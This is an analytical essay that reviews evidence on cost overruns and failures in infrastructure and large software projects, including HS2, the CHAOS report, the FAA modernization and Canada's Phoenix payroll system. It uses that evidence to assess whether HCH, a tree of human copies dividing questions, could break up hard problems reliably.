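Britain's HS2 railway was partly abandoned. In *The statistical blind spot in infrastructure risk analysis*, Johan Landman writes that planners put its cost at about £33 billion in 2012. By the time the government scrapped the northern section in 2023, some estimates for the much smaller railway that remained were near £100 billion. Engineers know how to lay track in northern England, so the cancellation is evidence about money and planning rather than about whether the problem could be divided.

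Sponsors may also abandon too few projects. Flyvbjerg describes megaprojects as easy to start and hard to stop, because sponsors commit to one plan early and keep paying for it. A government may finish a tunnel it should have abandoned. In other cases, managers keep a project going by changing its goal. A register of approved projects would help here too, if researchers found out why each project stopped or changed its goal.

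### Why the estimates are too low

In 2002 Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl argued that lying best explained cost underestimation. They reasoned that planners making honest mistakes would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimated them, and would improve with experience. Neither was true of the 258 projects. The researchers also rejected optimism as a primary cause because they thought a whole profession was unlikely to stay overoptimistic for 70 years.

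Interviews provide more direct evidence of an intention to deceive than statistics, which can't reveal it. The transport researcher Martin Wachs spoke to American planners who said they had to alter forecasts until the numbers satisfied their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered the cost forecast and raised the passenger forecast for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in 2013 that the first budget for a civic project is "really just a down payment". These accounts show that deception happens, but not how much of the average overrun it causes.

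The argument from one-sided errors is less convincing, because honest mistakes can also be one-sided. Suppose a planner lists 20 tasks and correctly estimates that each will cost 1 million dollars. If the project turns out to need five more such tasks, it will cost 25 percent more than planned. Planners can also list unnecessary tasks, but they probably forget necessary ones more often.

Even when cost estimates are unbiased, the estimates for the projects that get chosen can be too low on average. Suppose a ministry is choosing between two railways, each of which will cost 10 billion dollars. The planners' estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 billion or 12 billion. If the ministry builds whichever looks cheaper, it will choose one with an estimate of 8 billion unless both estimates are 12 billion. The chosen railway will therefore go 25 percent over budget three times out of four.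 With ten railways, this would happen 99.9 percent of the time.

Flyvbjerg describes a related problem with dishonest estimates, which he calls the "survival of the unfittest": the projects that look best on paper are often those with the most misleading figures. But the railway example doesn't depend on dishonesty. An HCH tree that compared many ways of dividing a problem and chose the one that looked easiest would be overconfident for the same reason, and comparing more of them could make it more overconfident.

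By 2018 Flyvbjerg and colleagues had given psychology a larger role, describing the root cause of overruns as human bias, both psychological and political. They said that delusion and deception complement each other. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui continued to call the choice between error and lying a false dichotomy. They attributed overruns mainly to the complexity of projects and to changes in their scope (what a project is supposed to include). Ahiaga-Dagbui, Love and colleagues (2017) had already criticized the dominant methods for studying the causes in *Toward a Systemic View to Cost Overrun Causation in Infrastructure Projects*.

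Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that changes of scope raise costs, but they see these changes as an intermediate cause. Planners know from earlier projects that scope changes are likely, so they are wrong to leave them out of the budget. This is a good reason to blame the planners for the bad forecast, but it does not show that they could have known which changes would be necessary.

Other researchers doubt that any single cause explains poor performance. Social Science Space (2023) describes a literature review that identified 18 causes, including coordination problems, and found that no single factor was responsible. Ika, in a profile by the University of Ottawa, distinguishes technical uncertainty from the political interests and personal ambitions of the people involved. Love, Ika and colleagues (2026) continue this work in *Rethinking Contingency in Infrastructure Cost Estimates*, which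 proposes rules of thumb for dealing with uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge.

### What would remain among copies with a common aim

Deliberate underestimation is the cause of overruns most likely to disappear in HCH. A worker who wants the original question answered has little reason to mislead the copy above her about how hard a sub-question is, and she isn't competing for a grant. If deception causes most overruns, then the record of megaprojects is weak evidence about HCH.

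Road projects give some indirect evidence of how much of the overrun would remain if planners were honest. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl noted that American road departments often receive money under a fixed formula, so they have less reason to understate costs than railway promoters, who must win approval for their projects. Overruns averaged 20 percent for roads and 45 percent for rail. The difference may reflect this incentive, but railways may simply be harder to build. If road planners are mostly honest, then honest planners still underestimate costs by a good deal.

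Managers in private companies don't need to win over voters, but according to a review in The Wall Street Journal, businesses in Flyvbjerg's database misjudge costs and risks as often as government agencies do. This makes electoral politics less plausible as the main cause of these errors. It doesn't rule out deception, because company managers also compete for money and promotion.

Optimism would probably remain in HCH, since copies of an optimistic person would all share it. The copies might estimate better if they had records of how earlier estimates turned out, but somebody would have to build those records into the procedure, because no copy would remember earlier questions.

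HCH would still face some changes of scope. A railway's managers may add a station because a powerful mayor demands one, and copies with a common aim would have less of this trouble. But the managers may also change the route because the ground is softer than expected. An HCH tree would face a similar problem whenever the answer to one sub-question showed that the others were the wrong ones to ask.

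Because its labour would be free, HCH could at least plan for far longer than any company could afford. Budzier says that most projects spend 3 to 5 percent of their cost on planning, while those that meet all three targets spend 20 to 30 percent. Very few projects meet all three, so the difference may partly reflect what kinds of projects they are.

Better planning, though, can mean predicting the total cost more accurately or identifying in advance what will raise it. The record of overruns mainly concerns the first, which is easier. A planner who knows that similar railways cost 45 percent more than their estimates can add 45 percent and come close to the final cost, without knowing whether the extra money will be spent on soft ground or on moving water pipes. But a worker in HCH who knows that her list of sub-questions is usually incomplete still has to work out which question is missing.

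## How often large software projects fail

Software is a closer comparison for HCH than railways or tunnels. Most of the cost of a software project goes to paying people to work out what to write, so ground conditions and material prices rarely explain a failure. Programmers who divide up a program also have to decide exactly what each part needs from the others. The best-known survey of software projects also counted abandoned projects, which the main construction studies left out.

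### The CHAOS report

In 1994 the Standish Group, an American research firm, surveyed 365 IT managers, whose answers covered 8,380 software applications. Its report, *CHAOS* (1995), counted 16.2 percent of projects as successful, meaning that they finished on time and on budget with all their planned features. Another 52.7 percent were "challenged", meaning that they finished late, over budget or with features missing. Organizations cancelled the remaining 31.1 percent. The success rate was 9 percent at companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars and 28 percent at those with revenue between 100 and 200 million.

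The most famous figure was an average cost overrun of 189 percent. A committee advising the American president on technology drew on the report in 1999. *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns*, a 2006 review by Jørgensen and Moløkken, describes less helpful uses. A report on one project that cost about two and a half times its estimate found this not so bad because the industry average was worse. A consultancy compared its own overruns with the 189 percent and called itself one of the elite. Companies selling project management tools quoted the figures so often that Cutter Benchmark Review's *The Chaos Report* (2001) blamed them for a tremendous waste of money.

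Standish's numbers are still in use. In March 2025, Jaquith showed Michigan legislators a Standish figure that put the success rate of government software contracts above $6 million at only 11 percent (*Reducing IT Project Risk*, 2025).

### What the critics found

Jørgensen and Moløkken could not work out what the 189 percent meant. In one place Standish wrote that challenged projects would exceed their estimates by 189 percent, and in another that they would cost 189 percent of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89 percent. For a project estimated at 1 million dollars, the final cost would be 2.89 million under the first reading and 1.89 million under the second. The two researchers checked 50 web pages that quoted the figure, and half used each reading.

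Standish's breakdown of the overruns, which covers challenged and cancelled projects together, supports the lower reading. The last two columns below estimate the average by assuming projects lie near the middle of each range.

| Cost overrun | Share of answers | Assumed overrun | Adds to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 15.5% | 10% | 1.6 points |
| 21–50% | 31.5% | 35% | 11.0 points |
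| 51–100% | 29.6% | 75% | 22.2 points |
| 101–200% | 10.2% | 150% | 15.3 points |
| 201–400% | 8.8% | 300% | 26.4 points |
| Over 400% | 4.4% | 400% | 17.6 points |

The total is about 94 percent. For the average to reach 189 percent, the projects in the bottom row would need overruns of more than 2,500 percent each. Standish also wrote that almost a third of these projects had overruns of "150 to 200%", but the matching share in the table, 29.6 percent, is for overruns of 51 to 100 percent. In the text, Standish apparently counted the original estimate as part of the overrun.

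Even 89 percent is much higher than other researchers found. Three surveys published between 1984 and 1992 found average overruns of 33 or 34 percent. Those surveys included successful projects, which Standish left out of its average. Successes made up 16 percent of Standish's projects, and including them with no overrun would lower its average only to about 75 percent.

The sample probably explains much of the gap. Standish refused to tell Jørgensen and Moløkken how it had chosen projects, saying this would be like giving its business away for free. But they found in a later edition of the report that Standish had called and written to a random sample of executives and asked them to "share failure stories". Standish's average overrun fell from 189 percent in 1994 to 142 percent in 1996, 69 percent in 1998 and 43 percent in 2002. It is more likely that Standish stopped asking for failure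 stories than that the industry halved its overruns in two years.

Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef objected to the definitions themselves in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010). They applied Standish's categories to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that padding an estimate makes a project more likely to count as a success. Suppose two companies each spend $1 million writing a program, but one had forecast $950,000 and the other $2 million. The first company's forecast was far better, but its project counts as challenged and the second company's as a success. Eveleens and Verhoef concluded that an average across organizations is meaningless when their forecasting habits differ and are unknown.

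These criticisms do not overturn the finding that software projects often exceed their estimates, by about a third on average in the older surveys. But they leave the 31 percent cancellation rate, the figure closest to what the argument about HCH requires, without support. Neither pair of critics tested that rate directly, but a survey that asks for failure stories will collect too many cancelled projects and too many expensive ones.

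Two of Standish's case studies may be more useful than its percentages. American Airlines led CONFIRM, a project to build a reservation system for Marriott, Hilton and the car rental firm Budget. It collapsed after costing 165 million dollars. At about the same time, Hyatt built a reservation system for its own hotels ahead of schedule for 15 million. CONFIRM was probably harder, because it had to serve three other companies and handle cars as well as hotels. But someone who heard only about CONFIRM might have concluded that hotel reservations were too complicated to divide among programmers.

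### Most projects near budget and a few far beyond it

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) is a much better source for costs. It covers 5,392 IT projects that organizations in 66 countries completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so the typical project met its estimate, and overruns and underruns were about equally common. But the mean ratio was 1.8, an average overrun of 80 percent.

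The difference comes from a few extreme cases. The worst was a minor customization budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. It alone adds about six percentage points to the average overrun of all 4,677 projects.

Statisticians call this pattern a fat tail, meaning that extreme results are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that projects costing more than twice their estimate roughly follow a power law, in which the frequency of a ratio *x* of actual to estimated cost is proportional to *x*^−2.3. The chance of exceeding a ratio *x* is then proportional to *x*^−1.3, so each doubling of the ratio divides the number of projects above it by about 2.5. Of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, about 41 percent cost more than four times the estimate, and 5 percent cost more than 20 times the estimate.

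The tail contains 495 of the 4,677 projects, or about 11 percent. The published figure of 26.5 percent does not fit that total. By this formula, about 4 percent of all projects would cost more than four times their estimate. If costs followed a bell curve centred on the estimate, with a standard deviation of half the estimate, an overrun that large would occur in about one in a billion projects.

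An exponent between 2 and 3 also means that the average overrun stabilizes very slowly as researchers add projects, while the variance, the usual measure of spread, never stabilizes. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the expected maximum grows with the number of projects raised to the power 0.77, so the worst overrun in a sample ten times as large should be nearly six times as bad. The three older surveys, the largest of which covered 191 projects, may therefore have found averages near 33 percent partly because they were too small to include the rare, extreme overruns.

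The best-fitting exponent for part of the tail is below 2, and a power law that continued forever with such an exponent would have no finite average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore write that the average cost overrun for IT projects "does not exist". That conclusion is too strong, because it is drawn from a finite set of projects and every sponsor would eventually run out of money.

A fat tail of overruns could be a problem for HCH despite its unlimited supply of labour. A company can leave the same programmer for another year on a component that takes 20 times as long as expected, but a worker in an HCH tree has a fixed time limit and can only divide the job again. If the overruns of sub-questions resembled those of whole projects, about 43 of a task's 1,000 sub-questions would need more than four times the expected work. The tree could supply that labour only if those 43 could be split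 further.

### What the sample leaves out

Flyvbjerg and colleagues contacted 367 firms, and 29 agreed to take part. Some of the 29 were consultants and software suppliers, so together they provided data on 2,739 projects from 872 firms. Data on the other 2,653 projects came from 104 American government agencies through freedom of information requests. As in Flyvbjerg's construction data, this selection probably makes overruns look smaller than they are.

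The sample also excludes cancelled projects, because organizations rarely keep final figures for them. The number missing is unknown, but it would be about 2,400 if organizations had cancelled projects at Standish's rate of 31 percent.

Most of the projects in the sample were small, with a median estimate of about $700,000, although the largest estimate was nearly $600 million. Flyvbjerg and colleagues divided the projects into three equal groups by estimated cost and found no significant difference between the tails of the groups' cost overruns. Judging by this test, an expensive project is no more likely than a cheap one to cost ten times its estimate.

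Other evidence suggests that size does matter. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study by Oxford and the consultancy McKinsey in which large IT projects went 45 percent over budget on average. They also cite figures from the American defence department showing that only 35 percent of its IT projects were within budget in 2020. The Standish Group's *CHAOS* (1999) reported that smaller projects were consistently more successful, though this comes from the same unexplained surveys.

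The missing cancellations might reconcile these findings. A company can usually afford to finish a 500,000-dollar project that costs four times its estimate. If a 500-million-dollar project is heading for 2 billion, its sponsors are much more likely to cancel it, which excludes it from a study of completed projects. Large projects could therefore fail much more often than small ones even if completed projects of both sizes had the same overruns.

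### How one fault can spread

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the extreme overruns come from connections between components. Programmers who change one component may have to change others that rely on it, and then others that rely on those. The researchers compare this to a forest fire, in which lightning may burn one clump of trees or most of the forest, depending on how the clumps happen to connect. Managers can't plan all the connections in a program, because some appear only as the programmers respond to new requirements.

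They tested the idea by simulating a project with 300 components, each of which should cost one unit. Of these, 148 had no other components depending on them, 150 had between one and five dependents each, one had 25 and one had 75. The program picked a component at random and gave it an overrun of between 0.1 and 280 units. Every component that depended on it, directly or indirectly, then had the same overrun. They repeated this 5,000 times with new random connections.

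Suppose the first fault adds 30 units to the cost of a project estimated at 300 units. If nothing depends on the faulty component, the project costs 330 units, an overrun of 10 percent. If 75 other components depend on it and the fault spreads no further, 76 components each cost 30 extra units, and the project costs 2,580 units, or 8.6 times its estimate.

The simulated projects produced a tail with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data, but the simulated tail starts at 28.7 times the estimate and the real one at only twice the estimate. The formula fitted to the real projects would put only about 15 of the 4,677 beyond 28.7 times the estimate, whereas more than one in six simulated projects were beyond it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues treat the two sets of results as comparable and infer that managers may not be able to do much to contain overruns. It seems at least as likely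 that managers contain most of them, since the real projects did much better than simulated ones in which nobody intervened.

The simulation shows that connections alone can turn an ordinary fault into an enormous overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no information about the components of the real projects, so they acknowledge that they have not shown that connections caused the overruns in the data.

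If they are right about the cause, copies with a common aim would have the same trouble. In an HCH tree designing a payroll system, one worker might decide that an employee's length of service starts on the day she is hired, and other workers might rely on this when they write the rules for pensions, holidays and pay rises. If unpaid leave is supposed to count differently, all of those rules may be wrong. Even though nobody has acted selfishly or hidden anything, somebody higher in the tree has to notice the mistake and know which answers relied on it.

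Because its labour is free, HCH could do a great deal of this rework, but not always enough. Suppose each correction makes *r* further corrections necessary on average. If *r* is less than 1, one fault leads to 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) corrections in total, which is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if *r* is 0.9. Making ten times as many changes as expected might bankrupt a company, but HCH could do it easily. If *r* is 1 or more, the expected number of corrections has no limit, and adding workers does not help. HCH would need to divide the problem better, with fewer connections between the parts.

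It is uncertain how much of the record comes from connections and how much from politics. One government IT director told Standish that politics probably caused 90 percent of failures, while a director at a securities firm blamed constant changes. When Standish asked managers why organizations cancel projects, 34 percent of the answers were incomplete requirements, changing requirements or too little involvement by users. Another 20 percent were a lack of resources or of support from executives. These are opinions from a doubtful survey, but HCH would have much more trouble escaping the first group of causes than the second.

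### Replacing America's air traffic control system

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began planning to replace its air traffic control system in 1981. IBM became the main contractor for the replacement, the Advanced Automation System, in 1988. The system was supposed to give controllers new computers, software and screens, and to be out of service for no more than about three seconds a year. By the time the FAA gave up in 1994, it had spent more than 2.6 billion dollars and the predicted cost had tripled, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Software Fails*. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office blamed the FAA for underestimating the technical difficulty, failing to settle its requirements and supervising IBM poorly.

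The old software made the job especially hard to divide. The FAA's 20 regional centres had added their own patches over the decades, and most ran different combinations. A programmer could not learn what the new system had to do by studying one existing program, because there were effectively 20. *Software Failures and IT Management's Repeated Mistakes* (2025), which relays the findings of several later audits, adds that much of the code was in JOVIAL, a language from 1959.

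The FAA eventually did much of this work in smaller pieces. A later programme replaced the main computers and software at all 20 centres. It was almost four years late and more than 500 million dollars over budget, but the FAA accepted the finished system in 2015. The cancellation in 1994 therefore meant that the FAA and IBM had not managed to divide the problem with that plan and those requirements, not that nobody could.

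The FAA began trying in 1983 to replace the paper strips on which controllers record each flight, but most American facilities still used them in 2025. NAV Canada, the private non-profit company that runs Canadian air traffic control, first tested electronic strips in 1998 and was using them everywhere by 2009. It also took over a troubled government programme to automate air traffic control and got a heavily modified version working. An organization with a different structure could evidently solve some of the same problems. Comparing the two countries gives better evidence about the cause of the failures than either country's record alone.

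A smaller failure shows how two sides can misread an interface in good faith. In 2012 the FAA hired Harris Corporation to replace the equipment that controllers use to talk to pilots and one another. When the two sides changed the contract in 2015, the FAA thought it was clarifying its requirements, while Harris thought the FAA was adding new ones. The FAA ended the contract in 2018, after spending $160 million, including $71 million on two demonstration systems that didn't work. Each side had a financial reason to prefer its own reading, and copies in HCH would have no such reason. But a copy can misunderstand a sub-question just as sincerely, and no contract dispute would reveal the misunderstanding.

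The FAA's current modernization programme, NextGen, has delivered little, but a count of cancelled projects would not include it because it has not collapsed. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that it had cost more than 15 billion dollars by the end of 2024 and achieved about 16 percent of its expected benefits. In 2013 the FAA expected benefits worth 199 billion dollars by 2030, but its 2024 forecast was 63 billion by 2040.

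### Canada's Phoenix payroll system

In 2016 the Canadian government replaced a 40-year-old payroll system with Phoenix, a commercial package adapted to the government's roughly 80,000 pay rules. Phoenix also had to exchange information with 34 personnel systems across 101 agencies. The Auditor General of Canada reported in 2018 that IBM had estimated that building Phoenix would cost 274 million Canadian dollars, but the project's budget was 155 million.

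They made up the difference by removing or postponing more than 100 of Phoenix's 984 functions, reducing testing and cancelling a pilot. Before the launch they knew that it had serious security problems and could not perform some necessary tasks, such as calculating retroactive pay. They launched it anyway, and nobody outside the project had both the authority and the information to stop them.

The Auditor General called the Phoenix project an "incomprehensible failure". About 70 percent of the 430,000 employees whom Phoenix paid had errors in their pay. By 2018 there were 384,000 errors that affected how much people received, and a third of employees still had errors in the financial year 2023–24. A coroner linked one employee's suicide to the strain of the pay problems. The cost has passed 5.1 billion Canadian dollars, more than 16 times the 309 million that ITPro's *Phoenix Pay* gives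 for the first contract and associated development.

Much of this would not apply to HCH. The managers skipped tests to save money and meet a deadline, and workers who cost nothing would have no reason to skip them. The number of rules might also be less of an obstacle. With 80,000 rules, about 3.2 billion pairs could conflict, far too many for a payroll department to examine, but a large HCH tree could give each pair to a separate worker. This would find the conflicts that someone can recognize from two rules alone, but would miss any that depend on a third rule or on how a particular department has always paid its night shifts.

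IBM's defence is more worrying for HCH. In 2018 an IBM executive said that the software was working as designed, and that training and business processes were not the company's responsibility. Even if he was right, hundreds of thousands of people had errors in their pay. An HCH tree could fail in the same way if nobody in it asked a necessary sub-question. Jaquith's presentation shows the same problem in a review of 35 billion dollars of American defence spending, where 46 percent of the systems met their written specifications but not their users' needs.

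Canada had already abandoned an earlier payroll replacement in 1995, but the managers of Phoenix thought its lessons did not apply to them. *Crash Course* (2013), a report by the California Senate Office of Oversight and Outcomes, describes a state payroll project that cost more than a quarter of a billion dollars over ten years and collapsed twice, despite several layers of oversight meant to catch problems early. Supporters who expect HCH to spend most of its effort on checking need to explain why its checkers would notice more. The California case doesn't show that HCH's checkers would miss problems, since government overseers may see a problem but lack the power or the will to act on it.

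### The record since 2005

Robert Charette has covered software failures for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum since 2005. In *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing* (2025), he reported that worldwide IT spending had grown since then from 1.7 trillion to 5.6 trillion dollars a year, after inflation, but he thought that success rates had not markedly improved. *How IT Managers Fail Software Projects* (Nielsen, 2025) quotes his figures for the cost of software failures in the United States in 2022. Most of the cost came from failures of software already in use, at 1.81 trillion dollars, compared with 260 billion for failed development projects.

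Charette's conclusion about success rates is plausible, but nobody has measured them in the same way throughout the period. Overruns in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data did not change significantly between 2002 and 2014, which supports his conclusion for completed projects. However, he has spent two decades collecting failures, and IEEE Spectrum itself has complained that trustworthy data on failures is hard to find.

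Charette also argues that the overwhelming majority of failures involve avoidable causes that earlier investigators had already documented, such as unrealistic goals and unmanaged risks. This helps HCH's supporters in one respect, because if better management would have saved most failed projects, then most of them did not fail because their problems were impossible to divide. But Charette includes an inability to handle complexity among the common causes, and people keep repeating these mistakes after reading about them, so a list of warnings would not be enough to stop a tree of copies from making them too.

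A recent survey by the consultancy BCG gives a milder picture of ordinary projects. In *Software Projects Don't Have to Be Late, Costly, and Irrelevant*, nearly half of respondents said that more than 30 percent of their organizations' technology projects ran late or over budget, and the rest put the share at 30 percent or less. But BCG left out the largest and most complex projects because it would be hard to tell what had gone wrong with them.

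Reformers most often propose dividing the work further. Standish recommended small components and frequent deliveries in 1995. In November 2026, Sean Boots made a similar proposal in *Ending the IT Megaproject Curse*, a memo for the Canadian think tank IRPP. He writes that very large federal IT projects in Canada routinely fail, and he wants spending caps that would force departments to break them into smaller ones. Caps would limit how much money a department can lose on one bad plan, but departments would still have to work out where to divide the work. A government could replace Phoenix through ten small contracts instead of one large one, but the ten programs would have to agree on what to pay the same nurse for the same night shift.

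## Which problems organizations solve reliably

For some kinds of work, people clearly know how to divide the task. On average, solar farms cost almost exactly what their planners expect, while nuclear waste stores cost more than three times what theirs expect. An average over all large projects hides this range. The range may be more informative about HCH than the average, because people may know better how to divide some questions than others.

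### Overruns by type of project

Flyvbjerg and Gardner's 2023 book has a table of cost overruns for 25 types of project. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* gives newer figures for 23 types, and the numbers are close for the types that appear in both. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) adds the share of projects that met their budgets, shown in the last column below.

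| Type of project | Average overrun | More than 50% over | On or under budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 61% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | 4% | 63% |
| Wind power | 12% | 7% | 45% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% | 42% |
| Rail | 39% | 27% | 29% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 42% | 9% |
| IT | 73% | 18% | 59% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% | 26% (all dams) |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 3% |
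| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% | 0% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 233% | 52% | 9% |

IT projects and hydroelectric dams have nearly the same average overrun, but most IT projects met their budgets and most dams did not. Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes the book's figure for the worst 18 percent of IT projects, which went over budget by 447 percent on average. Those projects alone contribute about 80 percentage points (0.18 × 447) to the overall IT average, which is only 73 percent, so the other 82 percent of projects must have finished roughly 9 percent under budget on average. The worst 55 percent of nuclear plants had an average overrun of 204 percent, and the other 45 percent still averaged about 17 percent over. A sponsor should therefore expect a reactor to go over budget, whereas an IT project will probably meet its budget but could overrun ruinously.

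Older figures from the same researchers are different, although the order of the project types is almost the same. A brochure from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that Flyvbjerg co-founded, gives averages of 107 percent for IT and 90 percent for dams. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian dam, gives an average of 96 percent for hydroelectric dams, with a median of only 32 percent. The database had 11,123 projects when the brochure came out and later grew to more than 16,000, and a few disasters can change an average considerably.

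Energy projects come out in much the same order in a separate dataset of 662 projects in 83 countries. The Boston University Institute for Global Sustainability (2025) reports that solar and wind projects in this dataset carried less risk of overruns and delays, while the average nuclear plant cost 102.5 percent more than planned.

The Olympics are one of the more reliable types of project if the test is whether people finish the job. Every Games with usable data went over budget, but only the Tokyo Games opened late, because of Covid. Budzier and Flyvbjerg think the fixed date helps explain the overruns. Organizers who run into trouble can't postpone the Games or drop events, so they spend more money. HCH could similarly respond to trouble by using more of its free labour.

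### Repetition and standard parts

Flyvbjerg attributes most of the ranking to modularity. A module is a part whose pieces depend heavily on one another but only slightly on anything outside it, so its interface with the rest of the system is simple. For example, workers wire solar cells into panels, panels into arrays and arrays into a farm, and a fault in one panel usually stays there.

Making each panel is also practice for making the next one. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by 20 percent every time total production doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the labour per aircraft by 89 percent, but total production has to grow about a thousandfold.

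Builders of nuclear plants get far less practice. They usually design each plant for its site, and they can't build a reactor quickly, see what goes wrong and change the design. Japan started building its Monju reactor in 1986 and finished in 1995, but a fire shut it down almost immediately. The government closed it for good in 2016, after spending at least 12 billion dollars for almost no electricity.

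A unique project can also be made up of repeated parts. The architects of the Empire State Building made its floors as similar as they could, so the crews were in effect putting up 102 one-storey buildings. The tower opened on schedule in 1931 and cost 41 million dollars instead of the expected 50 million.

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* tests this explanation statistically. It classes solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as modular from the start and compares them with the other 19 types. The average overrun was 12 percent in the modular group and 54 percent in the rest.

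This evidence is weaker than it looks. Modularity has no accepted measure, so the researchers took the four project types with the lowest overruns and argued that these were the most modular. Choosing them this way guaranteed that they would beat the rest. Pipelines also make up 437 of the 612 modular projects, and IT makes up more than half of the other group. Without IT, that group's average overrun is about 33 percent. The 2023 book credited modularity for the good results of roads and fossil-fuel power plants too, but the newer paper puts both in the non-modular group.

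Software doesn't fit the explanation very well either. Programmers reuse standard components constantly, yet the worst IT projects have larger overruns than the worst projects of any other type in the book. Standard parts may not help much if people have to connect them in a new way each time.

Repetition also helps only if somebody remembers what happened last time. The Olympics usually go to a new city with new organizers. The International Olympic Committee has run a scheme for passing on knowledge from past organizers since the Sydney Games in 2000, but overruns fell only until 2008 and then rose again. A copy in an HCH tree is like a new host city, because she doesn't remember the questions that earlier copies answered.

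HCH's designers could at least start with an experienced person. Dams are among the worst performers in the table, but the Hoover Dam was finished early and under budget. Its chief engineer, Frank Crowe, had spent years building dams with a team that followed him from project to project. In an interview for KHL's *Megaprojects*, Flyvbjerg describes a hydroelectric dam project that went badly wrong after the client hired people from the oil and gas industry to build it.

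### NASA and SpaceX

*How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) makes the most detailed case for repetition. It compares 181 NASA missions with 22 SpaceX missions. It describes NASA's missions as one-off designs and says SpaceX built a platform, a set of standard parts that engineers reuse and improve from one version to the next.

| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost overrun | 90% | 1.1% |
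| Median cost overrun | 46% | 1.5% |
| Average time from decision or contract to launch | 82 months | 49 months |
| Average schedule overrun | 57% | 40% |
| Missions behind schedule | 9 in 10 | all |

SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket for about $390 million, while NASA estimated that developing the same rocket itself would have cost between $1.7 billion and $4 billion.

The cost overruns are not really comparable, though, because Ansar and Flyvbjerg measured NASA's from its own estimate at the decision to build, and SpaceX's from the price in its contract with the customer. They acknowledge that this favours SpaceX, and they checked that the company could not have stayed solvent while charging a tenth of its real costs. That check supports the finding that SpaceX is cheap, but it doesn't show that SpaceX predicts its costs well. Under a fixed-price contract, the measured overrun is zero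 even if the engineers need twice the expected hours, because the customer's bill stays the same. Schedule overruns are a fairer comparison, and the difference there was not statistically significant, although the data covered only 15 SpaceX missions.

NASA and SpaceX were also often doing different jobs. Many NASA missions were scientific probes such as Mars Observer, which carried eight instruments and lost contact with Earth just before it reached Mars in 1993. SpaceX mostly sold launches and deliveries. Comparing two organizations also can't separate the effect of a platform from their other differences.

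SpaceX found a good way to divide its work by testing one uncertainty after another: whether its engineers could build an engine, then reach orbit, then land a rocket and fly it again. The first three launches of its first rocket failed. Ansar and Flyvbjerg think that platforms generally come from this kind of experiment and failure. An HCH tree that can only think and write would have to find how to divide its work without physical experiments, which would save money but teach it less.

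### Problems that people know how to solve

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could put men on the Moon couldn't do more for people in its ghettos. Politics is part of the answer, but Nelson thought people also know far more about how to solve some problems than others. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), he points out that medicine can now prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill people, while there has been little progress in how schools educate children.

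Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, turned this into three rules in 2008. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains them with the example of vaccines:

1. The technology contains most of what makes the solution work. A nurse can give a vaccine without understanding immunity, and vaccination succeeds even in a badly run health system.
2. People can agree on whether it worked. Vaccines have always had opponents, but their effect on disease is hard to dispute.
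3. Research improves a standard technique that already exists. The first vaccine is more than two centuries old, and researchers have built on it ever since.

Teaching children to read fails all three, in Sarewitz and Nelson's view, because no technique works regardless of who uses it and no method has won lasting agreement. They found no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective over a century. This was probably too pessimistic, since trials had already found that systematic phonics helps beginners. Still, the results of phonics depend more on the teacher than the results of an injection depend on the nurse.

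The first rule describes a very good interface. Like the nurse, HCH's workers could use many results they have no time to understand, provided that somebody has already built the understanding into those results. The rule gives less reason to expect that the workers could invent the vaccine.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson was more interested in what managers can see. His book *Bureaucracy* (1989) sorts government agencies into four kinds.

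| | Managers can see the results | Managers can't see the results |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can see the work** | Production, such as paying pensions | Procedural, such as an army in peacetime |
| **Managers can't see the work** | Craft, such as an army at war | Coping, such as schools |

A pension office is the easiest kind of organization to run, because a manager can watch clerks process claims and check whether the right people got the right money. A school is harder to run, because the head can't sit in on every lesson and it is hard to tell how much of what a child learns is due to the teacher.

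HCH's users could in principle read everything the workers write, so HCH belongs in the top row. Its column depends on the question. If nobody can tell whether an answer is right, HCH is a procedural organization. Wilson found that managers in such agencies concentrate on making staff follow the rules, because they can observe whether staff do so. A peacetime army can drill perfectly and learn only in the next war that it practised the wrong things. Workers in an HCH tree could likewise follow their protocol perfectly and return a wrong answer.

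### Organizations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, began studying organizations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, which they called high-reliability organizations. Their examples included air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where they found constant training, several people watching the same operation, and junior staff with the authority to stop it.

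Air traffic control is a good example of divided work. Controllers divide the sky into sectors. Each controller keeps the aircraft in her sector at least a set distance apart, then hands them to the next controller through a fixed routine that covers little more than identity, height and route. She does this thousands of times, and radar quickly shows if two aircraft get too close.

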